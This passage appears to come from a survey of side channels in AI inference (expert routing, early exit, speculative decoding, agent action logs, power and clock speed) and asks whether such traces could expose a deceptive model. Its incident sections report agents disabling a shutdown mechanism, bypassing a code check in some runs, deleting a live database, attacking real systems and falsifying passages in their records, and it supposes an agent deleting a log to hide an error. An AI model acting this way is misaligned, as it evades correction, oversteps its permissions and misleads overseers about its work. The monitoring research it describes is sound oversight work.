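In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) tested whether experts that respond to a subject are responsible for the model's performance on it. They used Command A+, an open model with 128 experts per layer, and identified the 16 experts most strongly associated with each of six categories: mathematics, code, general knowledge, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. They set the rule for success before the main test. Switching off a category's experts had to damage that category more than switching off 16 random experts did, and the damage to any other category could be at most a third as large.

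Only the Arabic experts clearly passed. Switching them off raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) from 8.2 to 49 on Arabic text, with a much smaller effect on other languages. The results for the other categories depended on how the researchers measured them. The Spanish experts seemed specialized when tested on one collection of texts, but on Wikipedia articles, switching them off also made the model worse at Arabic. Switching off the code experts made the model much worse at predicting code but had no detectable effect on how many of 60 programming problems it solved.

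The same method found the separation between languages and tasks that earlier researchers had reported in Qwen3-30B-A3B, so the method can detect specialization where it exists. But Salomone and colleagues drew their main conclusion from one model and did not test any experts associated with safety or acting as an agent.

Their result has limited bearing on monitoring, because a monitor can use an expert that runs more often when a behavior occurs, even if the expert doesn't cause the behavior. But this correlation may disappear when the prompts, the writing style or the model's training changes.

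In *RouteVerify*, Du, Rossi and Hu (2026) found a correlation of this kind for mistakes in reasoning. They showed MoE models a solution to a problem and asked whether its latest step was correct. They then used simple classifiers on the router's scores to separate correct steps from wrong ones. The classifiers' AUROC, the chance of ranking a random wrong step above a random correct one, was between 0.80 and 0.88 in eight models. A classifier that used only the words in the step scored 0.74.

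Du and colleagues then replaced the router's scores with scores recorded during another solution, which changed the models' judgments. The scores contained information about correctness, but when they were replaced throughout the model, only one of nine models gave different judgments depending on whether the other solution's step was right or wrong.

A hardware observer would have less information, because the trace shows which experts ran but not their scores. When Du's group used only the weights of the chosen experts, the AUROC fell to between 0.69 and 0.79, about the same as for the words alone. The models were also reading solutions that contained mistakes, and recognizing someone else's mistake may not affect routing in the same way as knowingly saying something false.

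## Early exit and speculative decoding

A mixture-of-experts model uses different weights for different tokens but does about the same amount of arithmetic for each, whereas early exit and speculative decoding vary the amount. With early exit, the network stops partway through its layers once its prediction passes a confidence threshold. With speculative decoding, a small model predicts several tokens ahead and a large model checks them all at once. Both methods save the most time on easy inputs, so running time partly indicates how easy the input was. It could reveal deception only if deceiving is harder or easier for a model than being honest.

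### Stopping at an intermediate layer

An early-exit network has extra classifiers, called exits, attached to some of its intermediate layers. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing the Exit*, describe the usual test. Each exit turns the current activations into probabilities for the possible answers. If the highest probability is above a preset threshold, the network returns that answer and skips the remaining layers:

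```
for layer = 1 to 24:
    h = run(layer, h)
    if layer has an exit and confidence(h) > 0.9:
        stop
```

If a clearly written 7 gets a probability of 0.97 for 7 at an early exit, the run ends there. A smudged digit that gets 0.55 for 7 and 0.40 for 1 continues to the deeper layers. The `if` that decides whether to stop branches on a value the network has computed, so the trace depends on the input.

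Early exit has also been applied to language models, where the exit test can run separately for each token. A related design, mixture of depths, trains a model to skip unneeded layers. Carlini and Nasr had no public implementation of it to test, but concluded from the algorithm that its timing would leak information. Other models use more experts for harder tokens.

Tian and colleagues used running time to identify which exit an image classifier had taken, with over 99% accuracy. The reason the network stopped there is harder to determine. *Auditing Membership Leakages of Multi-Exit Networks* (2022) found that inputs from a network's training data tend to exit early, so an early exit may mean that the input is easy or that it was in the training data.

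A network exits early when it becomes confident, and training can also tie that confidence to something unrelated to difficulty. Tian's group trained image classifiers to use a particular exit for inputs with a chosen property, which could be irrelevant to the task, such as a person's ethnicity when the task was to estimate their age. Averaged over ten such properties, an observer who knew only the exit caught 71% of the inputs with the property, and about 79% of the inputs they flagged had it. The classifiers' accuracy on their tasks fell by less than 1.3%.

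In a language model, that confidence comes from the hidden states. Two early-exit models that write the same text can therefore have different traces, as two MoE models can. But an early-exit trace contains much less information about the activations than expert routing does. With four possible exits, it contains at most two bits per token.

### Early exits on an Intel processor

The *GATEBLEED* experiments used an Intel Xeon server processor with AMX, the matrix-multiplication unit whose running time can depend on the values it multiplies. To save power, the processor switches AMX off in stages when it is idle. A multiplication takes about 50 clock cycles when the unit is fully on and up to 20,000 when it has to power back on. A program on the same processor core can therefore detect whether a model has used AMX recently by timing its own multiplication.

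The researchers tried this on a six-layer classifier for handwritten digits, with an exit after the second layer. Over 20,000 trials, they distinguished early exits from full runs 99.72% of the time. The paper's abstract presents this figure as the accuracy of membership inference (working out whether an input was in the training data), but the experiment tested only whether they could tell which path the network had taken.

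A test for whether an input was in the training data was 81% accurate on a 24-layer transformer that could stop after layer 12. It correctly identified 78% of the training examples and wrongly flagged 16% of the other inputs. The reported accuracy for detecting the early exit itself in a transformer was 100%, so most of the mistakes about training data probably came from its loose connection to the model's confidence. Someone trying to infer intent would have the same problem even with a perfect record of the exits.

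The group also tried to detect which of two experts a small MoE model had used. One expert had 24 layers and the other had between 10 and 22. The method was 100% accurate when the experts differed by at least eight layers, 82% when they differed by four, and 46% when they differed by two, which is no better than guessing. In most MoE models the experts are the same size, so this result has little bearing on them. The group did not test GPUs, which run most large language models.

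### Drafting and checking

Speculative decoding works because a transformer can check several tokens much faster than it can generate them. A small draft model writes a few tokens one at a time, and the large target model then scores all of them in a single forward pass. The software keeps the drafted tokens before the first one the target rejects. It replaces that token with one from the target, discards the rest of the draft and starts another round.

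If the software always picks the highest-scoring token, it accepts a drafted token exactly when the target model also scores that token highest. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", each word is one token, and the draft model proposes "the city of Canberra".

| | Accepted in full | Rejected at the second token |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | the / city / of / Canberra | the / city / of / Canberra |
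| Target's choices | the / city / of / Canberra / . | the / planned |
| Tokens added to the text | 5 | 2 |

Accepting the whole draft adds five tokens because the target model's pass also produces scores for the token after the draft. In the other case, the target model scores "planned" above "city", so the software discards "city" and the words drafted after it, "of Canberra".

If a pass of the draft model takes 2 milliseconds and a pass of the target takes 20, either round takes 4 × 2 + 20 = 28 milliseconds. That comes to 5.6 milliseconds per token with full acceptance and 14 with rejection at the second token, compared with 20 if the target works alone. The two rounds involve nearly the same work, but an answer with many rejections needs more rounds. If *a*<sub>*i*</sub> is the number of drafted tokens accepted in round *i*, the trace becomes

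*T* = *f*(*n*, *m*, *a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub>, …)

apart from the embedding lookups and software shortcuts. With four drafted tokens there are five possible values of *a*<sub>*i*</sub>, so each round reveals at most 2.3 bits.

The rule is different when the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. Let *p*(*x*) be the target's probability for token *x* and *q*(*x*) the draft model's. The software accepts a drafted token *x* with probability

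min(1, *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*))

and after a rejection it picks a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, *p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)). Token *x* then comes from the draft with probability min(*p*(*x*), *q*(*x*)) and from a replacement with probability *p*(*x*) − min(*p*(*x*), *q*(*x*)). These add up to *p*(*x*), so the text has the same distribution as if the target had written it alone. The overall chance of accepting a drafted token is

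*α* = Σ<sub>*x*</sub> min(*p*(*x*), *q*(*x*))

which measures how far the two models' predictions overlap.

### Experiments on speculative decoding

In a 2024 study, Carlini and Nasr ran five open implementations of speculative decoding and related methods on their own server and recorded the encrypted traffic. They asked for either 50 random numbers or the first 50 numbers in order, and could almost always tell from the timing alone which they had requested. They used only the first 150 tokens so that the length of the answer would not reveal the request. In longer conversations, they could distinguish medical advice from programming help 89.5% to 99.8% of the time.

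Carlini and Nasr also found signs of such methods in commercial services. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered easy requests, such as counting to 100, no faster than hard ones, such as writing a program to test for prime numbers. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo was twice as fast on the easy ones. On the ChatGPT website, they could use packet sizes and timing to tell medical questions from programming questions about 80% of the time. Given stories in ten languages, they identified the language 48% to 49% of the time.

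Another of their experiments shows that the delay before the second token depended on whether the two models agreed. They put a secret number in the prompt and asked about its first digit. With a simple wording, the delay revealed the answer only 56.2% of the time. With a harder wording, the small model always answered "no" while the large one usually answered correctly, and the delay revealed the answer 97.2% of the time.

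In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) used packet sizes, which reflect how many tokens each round adds, to try to identify which of 50 medical questions a user had asked. The table shows their success rate at two temperature settings, which control how random the model's choices are. Guessing would be right 2% of the time.

| Method | Where the drafts come from | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 1.0 |
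|---|---|---|---|
| REST | A database of earlier conversations | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | A smaller model | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | Word sequences saved during generation | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE | The target's own internal features | 77.6% | 24.0% |

These figures are for questions the classifier had already seen, with up to 30 recorded answers to each. When the group rephrased the questions, the best results were 40% for REST, 20% for BiLD and 18.8% for LADE. The classifier had partly learned to recognize particular answers.

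When the group tested EAGLE on a server more than 1,500 miles away, the gaps between packets gave only 14.4% accuracy, and 6.4% under a simulated heavy server load. Packet sizes also depend on the number of letters in each token, but the group reports over 50% accuracy even after hiding that information. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, notes that this leak does not come from elapsed time alone.

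### Changes by providers and later research

Carlini and Nasr told OpenAI about their attacks in January 2024 and told Anthropic that April. One of their attacks on GPT-3.5 stopped working after about a month, probably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model, though not necessarily to prevent the attack. Some providers added random padding in 2025, but it does not hide timing.

In earlier tests by McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft, classifiers that used only timing had average scores of about 70% to 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. But the gaps between packets can have many causes besides speculative decoding. Pouryousef and colleagues could not separate the time spent generating tokens from delays in sending them.

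*Speedbumps* (2026) studies inputs designed to slow speculative decoding, and *Mistletoe* (2026) reports that such inputs consistently reduced the speedup for several drafting methods. A user's choice of words can therefore cause many drafted tokens to be rejected, regardless of the model's intent.

### What an accepted draft shows

The meaning of an accepted draft depends on where the draft came from. If a separate small model produced it, acceptance means the small model could predict the text. With LADE, acceptance may mean the text repeats an earlier phrase. With REST, it shows that the phrase is in the database. Wei's group used this to extract about 200,000 sequences from one such database in three hours.

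An honest and a deceptive target model that write the same text may have identical acceptance patterns. Suppose both use the same separate draft model and the software always picks the highest-scoring token. The drafts depend only on the text so far, and the software accepts each drafted token exactly when it matches the next token of the text. The target's weights therefore affect the pattern only through the text, and anyone who has the text and the draft model can work out the pattern without measuring anything.

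This doesn't hold when the software picks tokens at random, because the chance of acceptance then depends on the target's probabilities as well as the token it chose. It also doesn't hold for methods such as EAGLE, which draft from the target's own activations. In those cases the trace could contain information about the target that the text doesn't, but that information would be about how predictable the target's choices were.

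### Whether a lie is harder to predict

In speculative decoding, lies plausibly cause more rejections. A small model that can correctly name the capital of Australia will propose Canberra, and a large model that intends to say Sydney will reject it. Elaborate deception may also take planning that the small model cannot do. In an early-exit network, a lie might delay the exit if the network computes the true answer before replacing it with a false one.

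But the small model may be wrong. Many people think that Sydney is the capital, and a small model may have picked up the mistake. Suppose the honest target gives Canberra a probability of 0.9 and Sydney 0.1, and the lying target does the reverse. The chance of accepting a drafted token, *α*, is then:

| Draft model's probabilities | Honest target | Lying target |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra 0.7, Sydney 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
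| Canberra 0.3, Sydney 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

A lie is harder for the draft model to predict if that model has learned the correct answer, but if it has learned the misconception instead, the honest answer is harder to predict by exactly the same amount.

The draft model also receives the prompt. If the prompt calls for a false answer, as in Nyoma's roleplay, both models may follow it and produce the same lie. A draft model trained to imitate a deceptive target could also learn to predict its lies. Some lies are easy to predict, such as "I don't know" from a model that has the answer, while an honest answer may be harder to predict because it contains an unusual name or a long calculation. An early-exit network may likewise assign high confidence to a lie it often produced in training and low confidence to a difficult truth.

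Even when a lie does cause a rejection, the effect may be small. Once "Sydney" is in the text, the draft model takes it into account and may predict the rest of the sentence easily. If each drafted token has the same chance *α* of acceptance, independently of the others, a round with four drafted tokens adds

(1 − *α*<sup>5</sup>) / (1 − *α*)

tokens on average. For *α* = 0.8, this is about 3.4, so an answer of 200 tokens takes about 60 rounds. Chance alone would make that number vary with a standard deviation of about 3.7 rounds. One additional rejection adds at most one round, so an observer who has only the total time could not reliably detect it. A record of every round would show where the rejection happened, but it would look the same as a rejection caused by a rare word.

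In one of their attacks, Carlini and Nasr measured difficulty in a similar way, by subtracting the draft model's probability for a token from the target's. Both numbers describe what the models predict, but they don't show why the target prefers the token, which someone looking for deception would need to know.

### The cost of a fixed shape

An early-exit network would have to run all its layers for every input to have a fixed shape, which removes the time saved by exiting early. If half the inputs stop after 12 of 24 layers, the average is 18 layers, so running all 24 takes a third more work. Equal running time would not be enough to hide early exits. In the *GATEBLEED* experiment on handwritten digits, early exits and full runs took essentially the same time but left the processor's matrix unit, AMX, in different power states. Keeping AMX always on prevented this difference but used up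 to 12% more power. Keeping it in its lowest power state made execution 35% slower.

A fixed shape is an even worse problem for speculative decoding, because every answer of a given length would need the same number of rounds. That number would have to cover answers for which the target rejects every draft at the first token, so it would be one round per token. In the earlier example, a round takes 28 milliseconds and the target alone takes 20 milliseconds per token, so turning speculative decoding off would be faster.

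Hiding the variation from someone watching the network takes less overhead. Carlini and Nasr suggest sending one token at fixed intervals, or an empty packet when no token is ready. A 10-millisecond interval caused almost no delay but increased traffic by 50% to 300%. An 80-millisecond interval increased traffic by less than 10% and delayed each token by 4 to 13 milliseconds. The packets then arrive at a steady rate, but someone with access to the server's hardware could still measure how the rounds vary.

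Wei and colleagues tested ways to hide the number of tokens in each packet. Padding every packet to the same size reduced their attack to guessing but made the data in each packet 230 times as large. Combining the tokens from 20 rounds lowered the attack's accuracy from 65% to 9.2% for LADE but only from 100% to 52% for REST, and it made users wait longer for each piece of text.

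## Tool calls and what an action log shows

Early exit and speculative decoding change how much work goes into a piece of text. With a tool call, the text makes other programs run. An AI agent is a language model set up to work this way over many steps, with little supervision. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, describe its usual parts as the model, a framework that runs the tools, and a control loop:

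```
repeat
    reply = model(text)
    text = text + reply
    if reply contains a tool call:
        text = text + run_tool(name, arguments)
until reply contains no tool call
```

Suppose the model writes this:

```
{"tool": "shell", "command": "rm test.log"}
```

A dense model generates these tokens with the same arithmetic as any other tokens. An ordinary program then parses the line and starts a process that deletes the file `test.log`. If the command had begun with `ls` instead of `rm`, the process would only have listed the file. This branch is in software whose purpose is to run different commands for different text, so nobody expects it to be data-oblivious. Even if Premise 1 holds for every forward pass, the machine as a whole would still behave differently depending on the text.

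Let *w* be all the text the model reads and writes, including the tools' results, and *e* the state of the machine and the services it uses. The record of actions is then

*A* = *g*(*w*, *e*)

The model's weights affect the actions only through the text the model writes. If an honest and a deceptive model write the same tool calls in the same circumstances, their action logs are identical, just as their traces are if both models are dense. But the log can show effects that the model does not mention in its text, and someone who cannot read the text may learn a lot from the log.

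### Layers of record

Three kinds of record can cover the same deletion:

| Record | What it holds | Content or trace |
|---|---|---|
| Application log | The request, the model's text, the call with its arguments, the result | Content |
| Operating-system events | A shell started, and a process deleted `test.log` at a certain time | Mostly trace, with some content |
| Encrypted network traffic | The size, direction and time of each packet | Trace |

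Like a memory address, a file name in an operating-system event identifies what a process used but not what it contained. The arguments of a command, however, are content, because the model wrote them.

The application log covers only what the framework reports. *Agent-Warden* (2026) points out that if a model writes and runs a script, the log may omit what the script and the programs it starts do. *Silent Egress* (2026) used network traffic to show that an agent's tool calls can send out sensitive data without any sign in the agent's written output.

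Operating-system events fill some of these gaps. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) uses them to find unapproved agents on company computers without reading any content. One possible rule flags a process that looks up the address of a language-model service and then starts a shell. This method can't detect agents that run in the cloud or inside a virtual machine.

### Linking text to its effects

A record of system events does not include the request that led to them. AgentSight, a program that Zheng's group built for Linux, therefore records both the text exchanged with the model and events in the kernel, the core of the operating system. It copies the text just before encryption or just after decryption. It links an event to a reply if the agent's process or one of its descendants caused the event, if the event came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the reply, or if both contain the same file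 name, address or command. A second language model then checks the combined record for anything suspicious.

On three programming tasks, AgentSight slowed the agent by 2.9% on average. In another test, hidden instructions on a web page led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model flagged the actions as inconsistent with the agent's stated goal. This was a single demonstration, and Zheng and colleagues report no error rates. They use "intent" to mean the text of the prompts and replies, so their program can detect a mismatch between a request and an action, but this does not establish what the model was aiming at.

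The links can break if an effect comes late. An agent might schedule a task that the operating system runs hours later, from a process not descended from the agent's. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead attach a label to each exchange with the model and pass it on to the processes, files and connections that follow. Their program traced both test cases back to the original exchange and slowed three tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%. They have not yet measured how often the labels create false links or miss real ones.

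Even a complete chain of causes doesn't settle whether an action was justified. Bao and colleagues note that whether a change to the system's schedule is harmless or malicious depends on the request behind it. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly note that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it.

### Agents in encrypted traffic

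An observer on the network has much less information, but an agent's traffic is more distinctive than a chatbot's. An agent that makes images, for example, sends some text, pauses, and then sends a large burst of data. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) built a classifier, AgentPrint, that counts packets and bytes in short time intervals. It was 94.1% accurate at identifying which of five kinds of behavior an agent was engaged in, and 86.7% accurate at identifying which of 50 agents a user had contacted. The prompts were designed to trigger each agent's main function, which probably made the agents easier to tell apart than in casual use.

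The group then tried to infer which of 12 occupational categories people belonged to from the agents they used. The correct category was among the top three guesses 73.9% of the time for simulated users in occupations with high exposure to language models, and 58.9% of the time when all occupations were included. For 49 real people, guesses based on their preferences among agents included the correct category 69.1% of the time. Three random guesses would include it 25% of the time.

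Pouryousef and colleagues, whose benchmark also covers teams of agents, used a team's traffic to identify which of ten kinds of task it was working on, with about 86% accuracy. Every agent ran the same small dense model, Llama 3.2 3B, so differences between models could not have helped. Using only the timing and order of the traffic, with all information about the amount of data removed, they still reached 54.0% or 58.7% accuracy, depending on how the agents were organized. A classifier trained on one form of organization was only 52% accurate on the other.

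A research agent that runs its model on the user's own computer sends no traffic to a model provider, but it still has to visit websites. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, found that such agents visit 70 to 140 domains. The researchers used the addresses and times of these visits to recover over 73% of what they call the functional and domain knowledge in users' prompts.

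These results concern the user's task. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, come closer to judging the agent's conduct. They recorded 3,114 agent runs, 416 of which involved cybersecurity misuse, and tested 13 methods of traffic analysis. All 13 classified more than 90% of the 209 test runs correctly, but 189 of those runs were harmless, so labeling every run harmless would have been right 90.4% of the time. Seven methods detected fewer than half of the 20 malicious runs. One of the better methods detected 17 and wrongly flagged two harmless runs.

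Four of the methods caught nearly all the attacks on websites but none of the runs where the agent wrote malicious code or tried to escape a sandbox, an environment meant to contain it. An attack on a website produces unusual connections, while malicious code looks much like other code once it is encrypted. Some other methods did fairly well on all three kinds of misuse. However, the training data included other runs of the same tasks. The researchers had also assigned the malicious tasks, so a correct answer identified what the agent had been told to do.

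### A deleted log file

Suppose a programmer has an agent run some tests, and `test.log` shows that an earlier change by the agent broke something. The agent then deletes the file. It may have done so because the programmer asked it to free disk space, because it misread a request to "remove the test logging", which meant some lines of code, or because it wanted to hide its error. In all three cases, the tool call is the same, and the operating system records the same process deleting the same file.

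The earlier steps help show why the agent deleted the log. A request to free space makes the innocent explanation likely, though the agent could also use the request as an excuse. If the log takes up 12 kilobytes and the agent left 40 gigabytes of temporary files alone, saving space is a poor explanation. Whether the agent opened the log first also matters, but it may be weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose only 1 in 100 such deletions is meant to hide an error, and the agent opens the log first in 90% of those cases and 30% of the others. Seeing that it opened the log raises the probability of concealment from 1% to about 3%.

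An investigator can learn more by restoring the situation just before the deletion, changing one thing and running the agent again, many times for each change:

| Change | If it was freeing space | If it misread the request | If it was hiding the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The log shows no error | Still deletes it | Still deletes it | Probably leaves it |
| The same request is worded more clearly | Still deletes it | Leaves it | Probably still deletes it |
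| The programmer says to keep all logs | Leaves it | Leaves it | May look for another way to hide the error |

This requires a transcript and a copy of the files as they were at the time. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating such incidents, lists these among the records to keep. Outside services that the agent used may be impossible to restore.

The essay reviews ten cases of alarming behavior that turned out to have more innocent explanations. In one, models working on math problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down. They stopped doing so once the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems.

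In another case, Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, had to add a check to some code and save the change. Existing errors in the code blocked it, and in 13% of runs it got around the check instead of fixing them. It did this less often when there were fewer errors to fix, which suggests that it was avoiding work. When asked what someone else should do, it never recommended leaving the errors, so it probably understood the task. The researchers also let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, and found no sign that it chose a narrower review after taking the shortcut. They treat this as weak evidence against concealment, since the model may have recognized or misunderstood the test. *Model Incrimination*, a paper that covers the same case, relies on agreement between independent experiments because nobody knows the true motive. Anthropic's CHIVE program makes such changes to prompts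 automatically, but the company does not treat the resulting explanations as ground truth.

Researchers who collect incidents usually have to judge them without rerunning them. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) tells its classifier to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. This rule seems reasonable for cases like one from April 2026, in which a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups. Ticong (2026), in *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After 'Guessing Instead Of Verifying'*, reports that the agent used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. But the rule would also tend to excuse a model that made concealment look like a mistake.

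### Similar actions with different explanations

Anthropic investigated several incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack. When investigators reran parts of the incident with clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model attacked much less often.

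Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. Investigators showed the results of its tool calls, one at a time, to other copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, only about 1% of the model's actions came with written reasoning that clearly identified the system as real. Adding evidence that the internet was real changed what the model wrote but had little effect on what it did. Adding a line that explicitly described the host as live did stop it from uploading malicious software by the original route.

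Anthropic first reported that the models attacked because they believed the targets were simulated, but later decided that this was too strong a claim to base on Claude's statements about its own beliefs. The reasoning also misled the company's newer monitors for sabotage and recklessness, which would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. A log that includes a model's reasoning is much more informative than a list of deleted files, but the model produces that reasoning too, and it may not explain the action correctly.

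Agents can also tamper with the records. When METR, an independent evaluator, compiled *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, none of the 44 cases involved an agent effectively erasing evidence from its logs. But in August 2026, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reported on OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsified passages. According to the agents' messages and reasoning, they did this because they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. Records kept outside an agent's control are therefore safer evidence than records it can change.

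### Plans without actions

Tool calls are still the easiest place to observe what a model does. *When Agents Handle Secrets* describes them as the main way agents affect the world. A command such as `rm test.log` is one readable line, unlike the billions of operations in a forward pass, which mean little to a person. The command also passes through software that an overseer can control, so an overseer who judges the deletion harmful can block it without knowing why the model attempted it.

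An action log does not show a plan that the model has not acted on. Suppose an agent would delete a log only if the log showed a mistake serious enough to get the agent replaced, and no such mistake occurs for a month. Its action log for that month could be identical to that of an agent that would never delete such a log. Rare behavior may also be absent from the logs. If an agent does something harmful in one run out of 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 runs will contain no example.

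Testing an agent in new circumstances can reveal what it would do in them, but someone has to think of the right ones. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal behavior as severe as that of Mythos 5. The company had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no intended solution within its limits.

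## Power, electromagnetic emission and clock speed

Expert routing, early exit and tool calls break premise 1 because they make a machine do different things for different texts. Premise 2 can fail even if the machine does exactly the same things every time. According to this premise, an observer's record depends only on the operations and addresses, so *R* = *g*(*T*). But a chip computes by switching transistors, and how many it switches depends on the numbers. If *V* stands for all the numbers in a run, a recording of the chip's power has the form

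*R* = *g*(*T*, *V*)

plus some noise. Since *V* includes every activation, the data-processing inequality no longer puts a useful limit on what the record can reveal. Two runs with identical traces may still draw different amounts of power, and researchers have to measure how much the difference gives away.

### Why power depends on the numbers

*Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues, 2022) divides a chip's power into static power, which the chip draws constantly, and dynamic power, which it uses when transistors switch and wires charge or discharge. A circuit uses dynamic power when its inputs change from one clock cycle to the next, so a multiplier that receives the same two numbers twice in a row uses very little the second time.

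Engineers estimate this effect with two counts. The Hamming distance between two values is the number of bits that differ, and the Hamming weight of a value is the number of its bits that are 1. In eight bits, 7 is 00000111, 6 is 00000110 and 8 is 00001000, so a circuit holding 7 changes one bit when it receives 6 and four bits when it receives 8.

The selecting program from the discussion of cryptography multiplies 5 by 0 for one value of the secret *s* and by 1 for the other, so the result is either 00000000 or 00000101. The program is data-oblivious, but a precise enough power measurement could still reveal *s*.

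*Hertzbleed* (Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues, 2022) found that both counts affect how much power recent Intel processors draw, and that the two effects add up. The position of the 1s within a number also affects power draw.

### Matrix multiplication on GPUs

Bhalachandra's group tested the effect on an NVIDIA A100, a data-center GPU, by multiplying pairs of matrices with 16,384 rows and columns. In one test, all entries of a matrix had the same value, and in the other, every entry was random. The GPU drew about 239 watts with the fixed values and 398 watts, or 67% more, with the random ones. It was also about 4% slower with random values, at 18.6 trillion operations per second instead of 19.4 trillion. Each multiplication takes about 8.8 trillion operations, so random values added roughly 0.02 seconds to a run of 0.45 seconds.

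The group then filled the matrices half with random numbers and half with zeros. Power rose as they mixed the two more finely, and the finest mixture drew as much power as the fully random matrices. Power depended less on the values than on how often they changed from one row or column to the next.

On a 64-core AMD processor, random matrices took 19% more power than fixed ones but almost exactly the same time. The processor was using only about two thirds of its rated power, whereas the GPU was nearly at its 400-watt limit.

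Gregersen, Patel and Choukse avoided that limit in *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs* (2024) by choosing 2,048 × 2,048 matrices, the largest power-of-two size that did not consistently slow down their A100. Changing only the values in the matrices changed power use by up to 38%, while the average running time stayed the same to within microseconds. Even reordering the same values could reduce power use. Two other data-center GPUs showed the same trends, and an older workstation GPU showed smaller changes.

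Gregersen and colleagues suspected that power depends on how many bits flip or how many are 1, but they had not confirmed it. Power was usually lower when the bits of the multiplied numbers were more alike, though not always. It also shifted by as much as 10 watts when the group moved to another virtual machine, probably because individual GPUs differ.

Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, came across a timing difference by accident. They were comparing two ways of sending data between GPUs, and one seemed to make the matrix multiplications faster. It turned out that one program had filled its weights with random numbers, while the other was using whatever happened to be in memory. The advantage disappeared once both used the same kind of weights. The group then tested different weights on one B300, a recent NVIDIA GPU, keeping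 the matrix sizes the same:

| Weights | Eight multiplications grouped together | One large multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Normally distributed | 31.1 ms | 24.7 ms |
| Random signs, equal magnitude | 26.0 ms | 24.2 ms |
| All the same value | 20.6 ms | 24.4 ms |
| All zero | 18.9 ms | 19.4 ms |

These are medians of only five timings from a single run, and Tao and colleagues did not record power or clock speed. In a separate stress test, a B300 at its power limit lowered its clock from 1,174 to 960 megahertz and slowed down roughly in proportion, but that test varied the sizes of the matrices, not their values. They therefore think power is a plausible explanation but do not claim to have found the cause. Ujeniya gives more direct evidence on a university blog, reporting that a GPU multiplied random matrices more slowly than constant ones and at a lower average clock speed.

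None of these matrices came from a language model answering a question. An honest answer and a lie from the same model use the same weights, and both produce irregular activations, unlike a matrix of zeros. Gregersen's group also found that changing the spread of normally distributed values had no significant effect on power. The average power of the two answers would therefore probably differ by far less than 67%. A very detailed recording could still pick up differences that don't show in the average.

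### How power affects running time

Modern chips adjust their clock speed to stay within limits on power and temperature. The time a program takes is

time = number of clock cycles / clock speed

so the same number of cycles can take different times. A program of 10 billion cycles takes 2.27 seconds at 4.4 gigahertz and 2.33 seconds at 4.3.

Wang's group had all the cores of an Intel desktop processor repeatedly shift the bits of a 64-bit number that contained 16, 32 or 48 ones. The processor alternated between 4.3 and 4.4 gigahertz in every case, but it spent more time at the lower speed when the number had more ones. For some other instructions, the researchers had to run additional work in the background before the processor reached its limit and the effect appeared.

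Taneja, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Hot Pixels*, found that what an observer can learn depends on which limit a chip reaches first:

| What limits the chip | What varies with the work |
|---|---|
| Its maximum clock speed | Power and temperature |
| Its power | Clock speed and temperature |
| Its temperature | Clock speed and power |

They showed this with Apple's M1 chip, which is used in both a fanless laptop and a well-cooled desktop. On the heat-limited laptop, the chip ran at 2.8 gigahertz when adding decimal numbers and 3.0 when adding whole numbers. On the desktop, it ran at 3.2 gigahertz for both, but the two operations drew different amounts of power, 11.8 and 13.7 watts. They also distinguished between different numbers processed by the same instruction, on processors and GPUs from several manufacturers.

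A program in a web browser can exploit this without reading a power sensor. Web pages can apply visual filters to content from other sites, and browser developers had tried to make those filters take the same time for every color. Taneja and colleagues used the filters to load the chip so heavily that it slowed down by an amount that depended on a pixel's color. By timing the filters, they recovered images from other sites.

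So premise 2 can fail for a language model even if the observer can only measure time. But the chip has to be close to a limit, and its speed depends on the total power of everything it is doing. Wang's group notes that the processor adjusts its speed based on millions of cycles at a time, so a brief difference in a few numbers is hard to detect.

### The dispute over Hertzbleed

Wang and colleagues turned this effect into an attack on SIKE, a method of agreeing on encryption keys that was then a candidate for a post-quantum standard. They tested constant-time versions from Cloudflare and Microsoft. They sent specially prepared messages that made the program work mostly with zeros if a particular bit of the secret key had a certain value. The processor then used less power and ran faster, so replies came sooner. They used the response times to recover the full key over a network, in 36 hours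 from Cloudflare's version and 89 hours from Microsoft's.

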